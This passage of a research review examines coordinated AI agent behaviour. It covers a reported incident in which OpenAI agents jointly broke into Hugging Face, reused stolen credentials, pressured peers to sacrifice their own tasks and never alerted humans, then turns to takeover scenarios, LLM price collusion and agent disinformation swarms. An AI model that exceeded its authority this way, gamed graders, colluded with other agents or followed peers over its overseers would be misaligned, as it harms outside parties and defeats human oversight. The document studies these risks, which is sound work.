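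The agents corrected other mistakes. When their machines restarted, some blamed a memory shortage, but this theory lost support after others reported restarts without one. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come and told a team to prepare for it. The prediction failed, and others soon rejected the reasoning behind it. A later forecast persuaded some agents to hurry their plans before it also proved wrong. Agents eventually built an automatic log to time the restarts accurately.

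Agents had no such evidence to test their belief about grading. Any agent could see a restart that contradicted a theory, but an agent that submitted its calculated flag stopped before it could learn its score. Agents left behind programs to report on grading, and PHASEONE[big] had hoped that these would reveal whether an agent had passed. METR found no report that did, but it did not trace in detail what agents finally submitted. Agent 49903, which had first proposed such reports, deleted its own reporting program minutes before submission and appears to have settled for the calculated flag. If it did submit that flag, it should have passed, and no other agent would have found out.

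## Why agents at OpenAI joined the group effort and accepted losses

The agents on OpenAI's message board faced a collective-action problem because each had its own task to pass, and working for the group used up its budget or risked failing that task. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the grading worked.

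METR's 90% figure covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of these took part only briefly. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the roughly 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of them. Many agents on the board waited for a sign that the attack could work. About 20% were taking part when an agent confirmed a first way in, and the share then rose quickly.

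### What the agents hoped to gain

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol look for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, which began at about 08:00 UTC on 11 July. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the grading program, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
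| Login details or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the grading or get the grading program, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. The investigators did not check these labels in detail.

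Nearly all the agents thus had a reason to join that served their own task, but this doesn't explain why they worked on the attack instead of waiting for others to post the results. METR noticed no agents free-riding, for example by working only on their own tasks while urging others to do research that everyone could use. Agents did prefer work that would also help them, and a few stuck to their own tasks. Agents rarely asked for anything in return for their help, though one offered to run a helpful program for another agent if it did the same in return.

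Some agents had both motives. JAN183411, which gained deeper access to Hugging Face and then coordinated part of the attack, hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its own task. It added that even failed attempts might contain new ideas. It also said that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

### Doubts, a refusal and a veto

The agents knew that nobody had authorised the attack. METR searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of this and found that agents often described their actions as unintended. It found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

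METR describes one agent that saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious and decided to avoid it altogether. A different agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details. Simon notes that OpenAI also reports agents that "walked away" from the group.

In another case, an agent obtained login details for an email account and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was proper, so it asked the board to consent or veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. Yet 38148c had found the Hugging Face login details and the first way in, so it apparently objected to manipulating a person but not to breaking into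 a company's computers.

A single objection stopped the email. If more agents had objected to the attack itself, the same habit of deferring to peers might have restrained it. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

### Silence towards humans

METR also searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person about the hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. The search returned ten passages, but only three to six were real examples, and no agent went through with a warning.

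One agent considered reporting exposed login details but decided that this was not its task. Another recognised a serious breach and wondered whether it could notify anyone, but concluded that no user was present. METR found no agent that went on to look for a way to report. One agent instead posted on the message board, asking for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs. It treated the board as the proper authority, although some of the agents there were probably responsible for the leak.

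The lack of an obvious way to report could explain why those few agents stayed silent, but not why well over 99% of the agents never considered telling anyone.

### Three agents asked to risk their own tasks

Joining the attack required much less of an agent than running an experiment that endangered its own task to gain information for the group. Some agents volunteered for these experiments when they were about to finish anyway. One noted that it would never see the result of its test and called running the test altruistic.

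Some agents that volunteered for risky tests may have stopped running as a result. On the evening of 9 July, an agent told the others to stop one such test after the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the preceding five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not confirm that the test was the cause.

Agent KAM1196A promised to run a test on the program it had been told to attack, reasoning that it should "obey collective", even though the test would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It then tried to put the test off for two hours, and another agent, ARVO36861B, pressed it to keep its word. In METR's reconstruction, ARVO36861B argued that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its calculated flag and so was "poisoned", while the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that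 its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness, its promise and the value to the others mattered more. METR did not establish whether it ran the test.

EARLY[big], whose name OpenAI partly removed, still had a very large budget when others recruited it for a test of the grading process. It considered whether going ahead would forfeit its own chance, and the others urged it to make the sacrifice immediately. EARLY[big], which was also poisoned, decided that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects might already be close to zero. METR could not find out how the test went.

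Agent 49903, the first to propose tests that reported on the grading, withdrew. It had prepared an ambitious test for its own submission that might have revealed a second way to pass. But it was over 90% confident that its calculated flag was correct, and it estimated that a second way would help in fewer than 5% of cases. It first put the risk that the test would spoil its submission at more than 10%, then at perhaps more than 20%.

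### When a contribution seems cheap

Suppose 49903's estimates were exactly 5% and 20%, and that a second way would work whenever the flag didn't. The agent would then pass 95% of the time by submitting the flag alone, and 80% of the time if it also ran the test. Running the test would lower its chance of passing by 15 percentage points. The strict check that the agents feared doesn't change this comparison, because 49903 expected to fail under such a check whether or not it ran the test.

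The benefit to others could still have been larger. If the test were certain to give 100 other agents a safe second way to pass, each agent's chance of passing would rise by five percentage points, which is five extra passes on average across the group. Agent 49903 should then have gone ahead if it valued another agent's success at more than 3% of its own. If the test had only a one in ten chance of producing a usable result, the threshold would be 30%. Agent 49903 could therefore have cared somewhat about the others and still withdrawn.

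For agents that expected to fail, the comparison looked very different. Let *p* be an agent's chance of passing if it refuses, *G* the average number of extra passes that its test would bring the others, and *a* the weight it gives to another agent's success. If the test is certain to make it fail, the agent should accept when

*aG* > *p*

If *G* is 1, an agent with a 95% chance of passing needs a weight above 0.95, which means caring about a stranger almost as much as about itself. An agent with a 2% chance needs a weight above only 0.02. Recruiters therefore had good reason to look for agents that were poisoned or had little budget left. ARVO36861B addressed both sides of the inequality when it argued to KAM1196A that *p* was zero and *G* was in the hundreds.

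However, the poisoned agents had misjudged *p*. OpenAI never ran the check they feared, so KAM1196A and EARLY[big] could probably have passed by submitting their calculated flags. ARVO36861B even appears to have asked KAM1196A to submit a wrong answer instead of its flag. Because the agents on the board had a false belief about grading, they thought they were giving up almost nothing when they made large sacrifices.

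### Five explanations

The inequality shows when helping would make sense for an agent that cares about others at least a little. It doesn't show why these agents would care, or whether they were weighing losses against benefits at all. At least five explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

The first possible explanation is training. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests that unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to delegate work and talk to one another. OpenAI's monitors found that serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. But complex cheating also increased during a training run that contributed to this model, so the trend could reflect a growing willingness to break rules as much as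 to cooperate. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Agents may also have treated requests from peers as instructions. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident. In its example, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective also fits this explanation. However, only 25 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour cited an assignment or a division of labour, and the first volunteers for tests of the grading took up a proposal without being ordered to. Agents also ignored some requests, including requests to pause.

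A third possible explanation is that the agents had the same goals because they were copies of one model. If they had cared only about the group's total success, they would have faced no dilemma and had no reason to free-ride. But KAM1196A, EARLY[big] and 49903 all treated their own success as something separate that they might lose, so the agents shared their goals at most in part.

Impossible tasks are a fourth possible explanation. They gave agents a reason to look for unintended ways to pass, and they meant agents had little to lose by helping others. They had played a part even before the July tests. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in training on 8 May that had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, although it had no internet access. While trying repeatedly to get around this restriction, it left a file in the package cache. The agent that left the first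 known request for help four days later was also missing a file it needed. Neither had a hacking task. But impossible tasks do less to explain why agents chose to help, because having little to lose gives an agent no particular reason to do so.

Simon offers a fifth reading, comparing the agents to crowds in a disaster, where many people help strangers at some cost to themselves. He suggests that agents on Moltbook formed only thin relationships because they had no pressing task, while those at OpenAI were under duress. He also cites work at Anthropic in which researchers strengthened an internal pattern they had labelled "desperation" in a model, which then cheated more on an impossible coding task.

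Simon limits the comparison. When people say they helped out of altruism, we normally assume their words are related to an inner state, but he says we cannot assume this of a language model. He also accepts that training could explain the agents' behaviour and that a description in terms of crowds could still be accurate. He points out that pressure is not enough to make agents work well together, because the agents in SILO-BENCH needed one another's data and still failed to combine it. His account is better at describing how the agents organised than at explaining why any one of them accepted a loss.

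### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test these explanations with harmless puzzles. Each agent would work on its own puzzle and have access to a message board. It would later receive a message inviting it to run a test that would end its attempt but let the others learn something about how the puzzles are graded. The researchers would measure how often agents accept. They would use scripted messages instead of real peers so that every agent faced the same situation.

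The researchers would then vary the conditions. Each explanation predicts that a different change should make agents accept less often:

| Change | Explanation that predicts a large drop |
|---|---|
| Use a version of the model from before its training in teamwork | Training to collaborate |
| Describe the test without asking the agent to run it | Peers' requests treated as instructions |
| Tell the agent that only agents running a different model would benefit | Shared goals among copies |
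| Give the agent a puzzle it can solve | Impossible tasks |
| Keep the puzzle impossible, but remove the deadline and provide an official way to communicate | A crowd under threat |

In another condition, the message could request the same sacrifice but make clear that it would help nobody. An agent that cared about the others would refuse, while one that simply followed requests would still accept. Researchers could also give some agents a simple way to contact a person. If those agents still reported nothing, lacking a way to report would no longer be a plausible excuse.

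Two versions of each of the five conditions would give 32 combinations. Testing a hundred agents in each would take 3,200 runs, usually enough to detect an average difference of about five percentage points. Outsiders could make most of the comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. But only OpenAI could compare versions of the research model from different stages of training, and it has deactivated that model.

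Without new runs, OpenAI could also check whether agents in the July transcripts accepted requests more often when they believed they were poisoned. This would be weaker evidence, because recruiters deliberately chose such agents and pressed them harder.

### What Ajeya Cotra thinks the case implies

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in her own writing than their joint report does. She thinks the incident went more than half of the way from the AI cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That earlier cheating typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She had not expected so many agents to cooperate or make sacrifices for one another, and she was also struck by how ambitious their projects were and by their efforts to falsify records.

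Cotra worries that a future group could keep a hidden set of agents running inside an AI company. The group might disable the systems meant to detect it and bring in newer, more capable models while the company handed over more of its work to AI. She expects leading models to be capable of the first step, a hidden deployment, by about the end of February 2027. The agents in July made little effort to deceive people, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been concerned about people rather than an automated grader, so she fears the next case may be less visible.

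Some readers asked how a takeover could happen within six months, since most of the routes they could imagine would not be available by then. Cotra then added to her account, and one reader took the revised version to mean that the six months applied only to the hidden deployment. Another reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, arguing that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and were communicating, hiding information and influencing the grader to do so. Others blamed the set-up, citing the large share of impossible tasks in ExploitGym or OpenAI's failure to cut the test machines off from the internet.

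In the busiest hour, 97 of the 100 agents were recorded as wanting information about the grading, which supports one reader's view that the agents were focused on their tasks. A group that wants to pass a test has little reason to stay hidden in a company after the test ends. But OpenAI also found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were seeking access and login details for the group's general use. This is closer to what Cotra fears, because those resources would help with almost any later aim.

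The cause also matters for her forecast. If impossible tasks were the main reason, developers could prevent much of this behaviour by removing those tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to give up. If the agents instead learned to put the group first from training in teamwork, they may do the same in ordinary jobs. Developers would find this tendency harder to remove, because companies want agents that work well together.

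## Evidence on economic uses of agent channels

The agents on OpenAI's message board exchanged information, login details and labour, but nearly always to pass a test. To pursue an economic aim, such as keeping a price high or accumulating money, agents would need several things besides a message board: a persistent identity, assets they control, a way to enforce promises, and an aim that extends beyond a single task.

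### Four requirements

An agent with a lasting identity can build a reputation, and others can refuse to deal with it if it cheats. Agents on OpenAI's message board mostly lacked lasting identities, since few signed their messages, and an agent's reputation was of little use after its run ended.

Agents on the board controlled some assets, such as login details, but OpenAI could end their runs at any time, and Hugging Face could cancel the login details. Money is technically easier to arrange. For example, x402, a protocol the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, lets a program pay for web services in digital currency. People launched Moltbook's MOLT token, so it is not evidence that agents owned anything.

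Promises between agents are harder to enforce. Software can enforce some, such as Vercel Board's leases, but the holds and vetoes on OpenAI's board depended on goodwill. Courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements, so cartel members have to punish cheats themselves, usually by cutting their own prices.

The grading project on OpenAI's board outlasted some of the agents that worked on it, but its purpose was still to pass tests. A company can give its agents a lasting aim much more simply by telling every new run to maximise long-term profit, as researchers do in pricing experiments.

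### Sellers without a channel

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) started this line of research. In the study, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. The agents saw all prices from the last 100 rounds and kept private notes, but could not message each other. They were instructed to seek high long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

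Economists compare the outcome with two benchmarks: the competitive price, at which neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge. In this market, where each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The version that only stressed the importance of profit brought total profits close to the monopoly level. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2.

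The researchers also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A sentence in notes that several sellers read might affect all of them, but this experiment changed only one agent's private notes at a time.

Collusion tends to be harder with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents running a version of DeepSeek-R1 took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. With five sellers, none of the ten runs reached it within 1,000 rounds. However, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports average prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level in markets where five firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The four large firms held back production. The smallest, with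 5% of the market, took advantage of this by producing more than its competitive amount, and earned over twice its competitive profit.

### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices alone do not show that sellers are colluding. They could come from habit or a misreading of the market, in which case another seller could undercut them without retaliation. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether sellers punish price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and measured how much further the other seller's price fell than in the original.

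Tran and Yu judged that only one of the nine language-model agents that set prices without special training, GPT-5.2, punished its rival for a price cut. It matched the cut in full, whereas a seller interested only in its current profit would follow about 40% of it. When they told GPT-5.2 that only the current round mattered, it also followed about 40% of the cut, so the full match evidently depended on future profits. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

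Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from how each seller's price followed the other's. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent instructed to ignore future profits, so this pattern is weak evidence of punishment.

They also trained small models against scripted rivals and then paired each model with its own copy. Pairs trained against a rival that punished price cuts and pairs trained against one that cheated could both settle on prices at twice their cost and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an inspector could not have distinguished them from prices and profits alone. Only the pairs trained against the cheating rival responded to a price cut, and they made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

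### How a common record makes cheating visible

In one of the cartel-like sessions, both GPT-5.2 sellers settled at 1.81. One wrote in its plan that it wanted to preserve this "stable $1.81 focal equilibrium", which is a focal point in Schelling's sense. The demand formula that Fish and colleagues published gives each seller's profit per round at that price, and after a 10% cut to 1.63:

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
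|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.81 | 1.81 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.63 | 1.81 | 36.7 | 23.0 |
| 1.81 | 1.63 | 23.0 | 36.7 |

If A cuts its price for one round, it gains 3.9. If B answers with the same cut in the next round, when A has returned to 1.81, A loses 9.8. The cut therefore pays only if B answers less than about 40% of the time.

In the experiment, B always saw A's price, but in many real markets sellers negotiate prices privately. B would then notice only that its sales had fallen from about 41 units to 28, which weak demand could also cause. If B recognised and responded to one cut in four, A would gain about 1.5 on average by cheating. Delay would also help A, because three rounds of undetected cuts bring in 11.8, more than one round of punishment takes away.

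If a shared record lists every sale, B can see the price cut immediately and avoid starting a price war by mistake when its sales fall for another reason. Because entries persist, a new run of B's agent can also punish a cut made before that run began.

The record has to be accurate, though. A seller could report a price of 1.81 and charge 1.63, so a marketplace's own log of sales would be more useful to a cartel than a board where sellers report their own prices.

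### Adding a channel

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean non-binding messages that are free to send. They can be informative when the parties' interests are close enough, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that reputation and repeated interaction can also make them credible. Sellers' interests only partly align, because each would like the others to keep prices high while it undercuts them.

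*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compares markets with and without a channel between sellers. Five buyers and five sellers, all running GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. With the channel, each seller could send the others one message per round.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
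|---|---|---|
| No channel | $87.71 | $613 |
| Channel | $90.52 | $451 |
| Channel, with an overseer reading messages | $86.24 | $365 |
| Channel, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Channel, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

The channel raised the average price by $2.81, from below the competitive level to just above it. With ten sessions in each condition, the uncertainty ranges for the two prices overlap. Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices, which also became more alike, but they earned less in total. Since they made more on each trade, they must have traded less often.

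Pressure had a much larger effect. The chief executive told the sellers in a message that they would be decommissioned if they did not maintain healthy margins. The warning about the overseer lowered prices on its own but made almost no difference once the sellers were under pressure. Agrawal and colleagues did not test pressure without a channel, so it is unclear how much the sellers relied on messaging each other to reach $96.

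Agents may propose cooperation without being able to sustain it. In a trading game, Tran and Yu let agents running a small open model, Qwen3-8B, send one message per round. About 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none threatened punishment, and no agent responded when another stopped cooperating. By contrast, in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two players in a bluffing game exchanged 1,869 private messages over 31 games and coordinated in every game. The bluffing game did not involve prices, but in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business built by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 came up on its own with a plan to coordinate prices with its rivals.

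### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Agents that have begun to collude may continue even after the original incentive is removed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's code. A rule allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only if it had received the complete log, but the logs were far too long to send through the channel between them. Because the reward favoured approval, the pairs began to approve work based on short summaries.

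Cahyono then told the agents that the rewards had stopped. Pairs running GPT-6-Luna still approved each other's work in 56% of episodes, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs in 97%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in all of them. Erasing both agents' memories ended the practice in every case.

Erasing only one agent's memory in effect replaced it with a newcomer. When the reward stopped at the same time, the newcomer always refused to approve unverified work, but its experienced partner still approved it in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to approve it too. With Gemini, collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new.

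The agents in this experiment had some excuse for ignoring the rule, because it was impossible to satisfy. When Cahyono gave them a channel that could carry full logs, they rejected nearly all faulty work. Pilot tests in markets gave no usable result, because new sellers had no competitive habit to return to. Still, a company that finds its pricing agent colluding might not solve the problem by replacing only its own agent. If the sellers also used a shared data store, the replacement could read about the arrangement there.

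### Search, matching and pooled buying

The features that help a cartel also help honest trade. A shared list of offers lets a buyer's agent find unfamiliar sellers, and a record of completed deals helps it avoid dishonest ones.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested agents as shoppers in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses and negotiate with them. With ideal search, leading models came close to the best possible outcome, but results worsened sharply as the market grew. The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as good quality. A marketplace could reduce this advantage by collecting offers for a fixed time before showing any.

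Language models can also make sellers compete harder. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people designed pricing rules, and some could consult a neutral language-model adviser. Markets with the adviser seemed to become more competitive. The adviser was Llama 3.3 70B, the least collusive of several models that the researchers had play the game themselves, so a different adviser might have had the opposite effect.

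Agents could also save buyers money by pooling their orders on a shared board. Suppose a supplier charges $10 a unit, or $8 in orders of at least 100. Ten buyers that need 15 units each would pay a total of $1,500 separately, but $1,200 if their agents combined the orders. One agent would have to place the order and trust the others to pay, unless the board collected deposits first. But buyers that dominate a market could use the same board to force suppliers' prices down, so competition authorities distinguish joint purchasing from a buyers' cartel.

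*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether collusion comes from the market or from the models. Sellers would make non-binding announcements that all of them could see and remember. When there is more than enough demand for everyone, sellers have nothing to gain from a pact, so theory predicts that their announcements will carry no information. Any collusion in that condition would come from the models themselves.

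### What competition law covers

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Neither law normally stops a company from watching its rivals' prices and independently adapting its own. Sellers like those in the experiment by Fish and colleagues might therefore raise prices without breaking the law. If their agents had discussed prices on a shared board, the messages could be evidence of an agreement.

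In an older case involving this kind of channel, the US Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that ran their shared fare database in 1992. It alleged that the airlines had negotiated through the database by posting future fares and changing or withdrawing them in response to one another. The airlines settled.

In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a booking system used by many travel agencies had sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that every agency knew about it. But a national court could presume that an agency that knew had taken part, unless it had, for example, publicly objected or reported the matter to the authorities.

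A message board for pricing agents would resemble that booking system, except that a company's agent might read a proposal that no employee ever sees. It is unsettled whether the company would then count as knowing about the proposal.

US officials have rejected the idea that companies can excuse their conduct by blaming software. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested judging whether any use of an algorithm is legal by imagining "a guy named Bob" doing the same thing. If Bob could not lawfully collect rivals' price plans and advise them all, an algorithm couldn't either. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Fish and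 colleagues also cite a law firm's advice not to publish information about pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat publication as communication with competitors.

### The argument that private networks are already possible

Some people who study AI risks argue that the infrastructure for secret collusion among agents already exists. Agents with thousands of different owners could talk over private channels, keep memories between tasks, copy one another's successful methods and pay for the services they need. No single company would see the whole network or be able to shut it down. The argument does not claim that such a network is operating today. Its links have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

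| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents with different owners | About 207,000 Moltbook agents with verified owners | Documented |
| Private channels | Direct messages on Moltbook | Documented |
| Memory that outlasts a run | OpenAI's package cache and DSEwiki | Documented |
| Copying of methods | Mailboxes at OpenAI, workarounds on DSEwiki | Documented among similar agents |
| Payments between programs | x402 and similar services | The means exist, but this does not make agents self-supporting |
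| Agents that copy themselves to new computers | RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute | Models managed many of the steps but not the whole process |
| One network that combines all of these | None | Not documented |

The argument also implies that agents may not need to meet the fourth requirement, an aim that outlives a task. If agents had to earn the money for their own computing, those that failed would stop, while successful ones would keep running and others could copy them. The network could then become better at acquiring resources even if no agent in it planned further than its current job.

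Agent channels should work best for tasks with results that agents can check quickly, such as whether a payment went through. Agents can then keep what works without understanding why. The channels should work less well for business strategy, where copies of one model may all approve the same bad plan.

The main objection is that the parts exist separately and may not work together, because different companies built them. Agents belonging to strangers would still have to find one another and trust what they read. The agents that organised well, at OpenAI and on DSEwiki, apparently had one developer and similar tasks, unlike those on Moltbook.

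No search could rule out such a network, although a single discovery could prove that one exists. Investigators found the agents on DSEwiki only about two months after the agents had stopped posting, so outsiders can miss even an open channel for months. That is a reason to keep looking, but failing to find a hidden network is not evidence that one exists.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that can cause them: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency and weak multi-agent security. The private-network argument relies on selection pressures and emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack. Commitment problems are the argument's weak point, because agents that cannot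 make believable promises will find it hard to run a cartel. They will also miss chances to cooperate for good purposes.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) builds on this work by examining which failures could harm a large part of society. In one scenario, trading agents in an electricity market settle on high prices without an agreement. The scenario is hypothetical but based on existing research.

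### Controls for agents that work across organisations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by who can set and enforce the rules. An organisation that governs every agent can change or stop the whole system, as OpenAI could with its package cache. In a marketplace that several organisations share, no participant can control the others' agents, so each depends on rules they have all agreed. On the open internet there may be no common authority. The volunteer moderator of DSEwiki could delete pages but had no power over the agents that wrote them.

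Reid and colleagues conclude that companies gradually lose control as their agents move into more open settings, and that protection there depends on public infrastructure such as standards for identifying agents. They leave policymakers to decide whether to intervene where nobody can currently act.

The pricing experiments suggest that written warnings are a weak safeguard against collusion in a marketplace and that enforced rules work better. Huang and colleagues found that agents told not to collude often colluded anyway when it was profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. Cahyono cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a ban in the instructions was unreliable but an enforced rule worked.

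An operator could also use Tran and Yu's test, which forces a price cut in a copy of the market to see whether other sellers punish it. The test requires a copy of every seller's agent, including its memory. A company can easily copy its own agents, but rival companies would have to agree to provide copies of theirs, or the operator would have to make the test a condition of entry.

The design of the record can also affect how easily sellers collude. Hidden price cuts undermine a cartel, so a marketplace could show buyers current offers but give sellers only delayed or average figures for their rivals' sales. Sellers' agents could still pose as buyers to see the offers, or post their prices on a site outside the marketplace's control.

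## Evidence on political uses of agent channels

Unlike a cartel, which only has to coordinate its own members, a political campaign has to change what people outside it believe or decide. Groups of agents could come to do this in three ways. People could direct them, as when a government runs a propaganda campaign. Agents could drift into influencing public decisions while doing ordinary tasks. Or they could pursue political aims of their own.

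Researchers have documented campaigns in which people use AI, but no large campaign run by agents alone. A test in July 2026 produced a clear case of drift, although the decision was about software, not politics. Nobody has documented a group of agents with lasting political aims.

### Campaigns that people direct

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared objective while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. Such a swarm needs little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

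Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as a sign of how expensive and slow human operators are, though they note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. They expect a swarm to do more damage by making an opinion look popular across many communities, or by harassing a journalist with what seem to be thousands of separate critics. They present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond.

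*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running campaigns at scale. It distinguishes four levels of automation. At the lowest level, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct many accounts with different AI-written personalities. At the third, agents begin to adjust messages and targets with less supervision. At the highest, they also change the campaign's intermediate objectives.

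The real campaigns they cite seem to belong to the lower levels. One state-backed operation published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. A report on Rwanda identified a pro-government network on X that used AI. They expect mixed operations to come before autonomous ones, with people supplying local knowledge and trusted accounts while AI produces content in volume. Language models still perform poorly in many African languages, which limits autonomous campaigns there but also weakens the tools platforms use to detect them.

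### What a shared record adds to a campaign

An account that posts for a year will depend on many separate agent runs. In each new run, the agent can read a shared record of where the supposed person lives, what they have said and whom they have argued with. Agents can also check the record to avoid using the same personal story for two accounts.

Accounts that pool their results can test messages much faster. Suppose 5% of readers respond to one message and 6% to another. A campaign would have to show each message to about 8,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. One account that reaches 200 people a day would need about 80 days, while 100 such accounts together would need less than a day. This assumes that the accounts reach similar audiences, and the test only measures responses such as likes and replies, which don't show that anyone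 changed their mind.

Once a message has succeeded, every agent, including those that start months later, can adapt it for its own audience. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of tests on message variants and spreading the most successful ones faster than people could.

Some campaigns may already be using the public web to store text for machines to read. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant mainly for the programs that collect training text for language models. If so, the network's claims could outlast its sites, because later models would have learned those claims in training.

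Individual posts in a campaign may look ordinary, but a shared record of assignments and results would expose the whole operation to anyone who obtained it. Platforms rarely have such a record, so Schroeder and colleagues want them to look for unlikely patterns of coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. They acknowledge that real grassroots movements can also post in sudden bursts, so a detector could mistake citizens for a swarm of AI agents.

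### An experiment with coordinated posts

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much agents gain from knowing about one another and reviewing their results together. They simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten campaigned for a political candidate and tried to spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 represented ordinary users, with profiles derived from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election, and half of them were sympathetic to the campaign.

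In the first condition, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they entered a private channel every five rounds and saw which posts had done well. Each campaigner then proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent condensed these into a shared five-point strategy. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

| Average result | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint reviews |
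|---|---|---|---|
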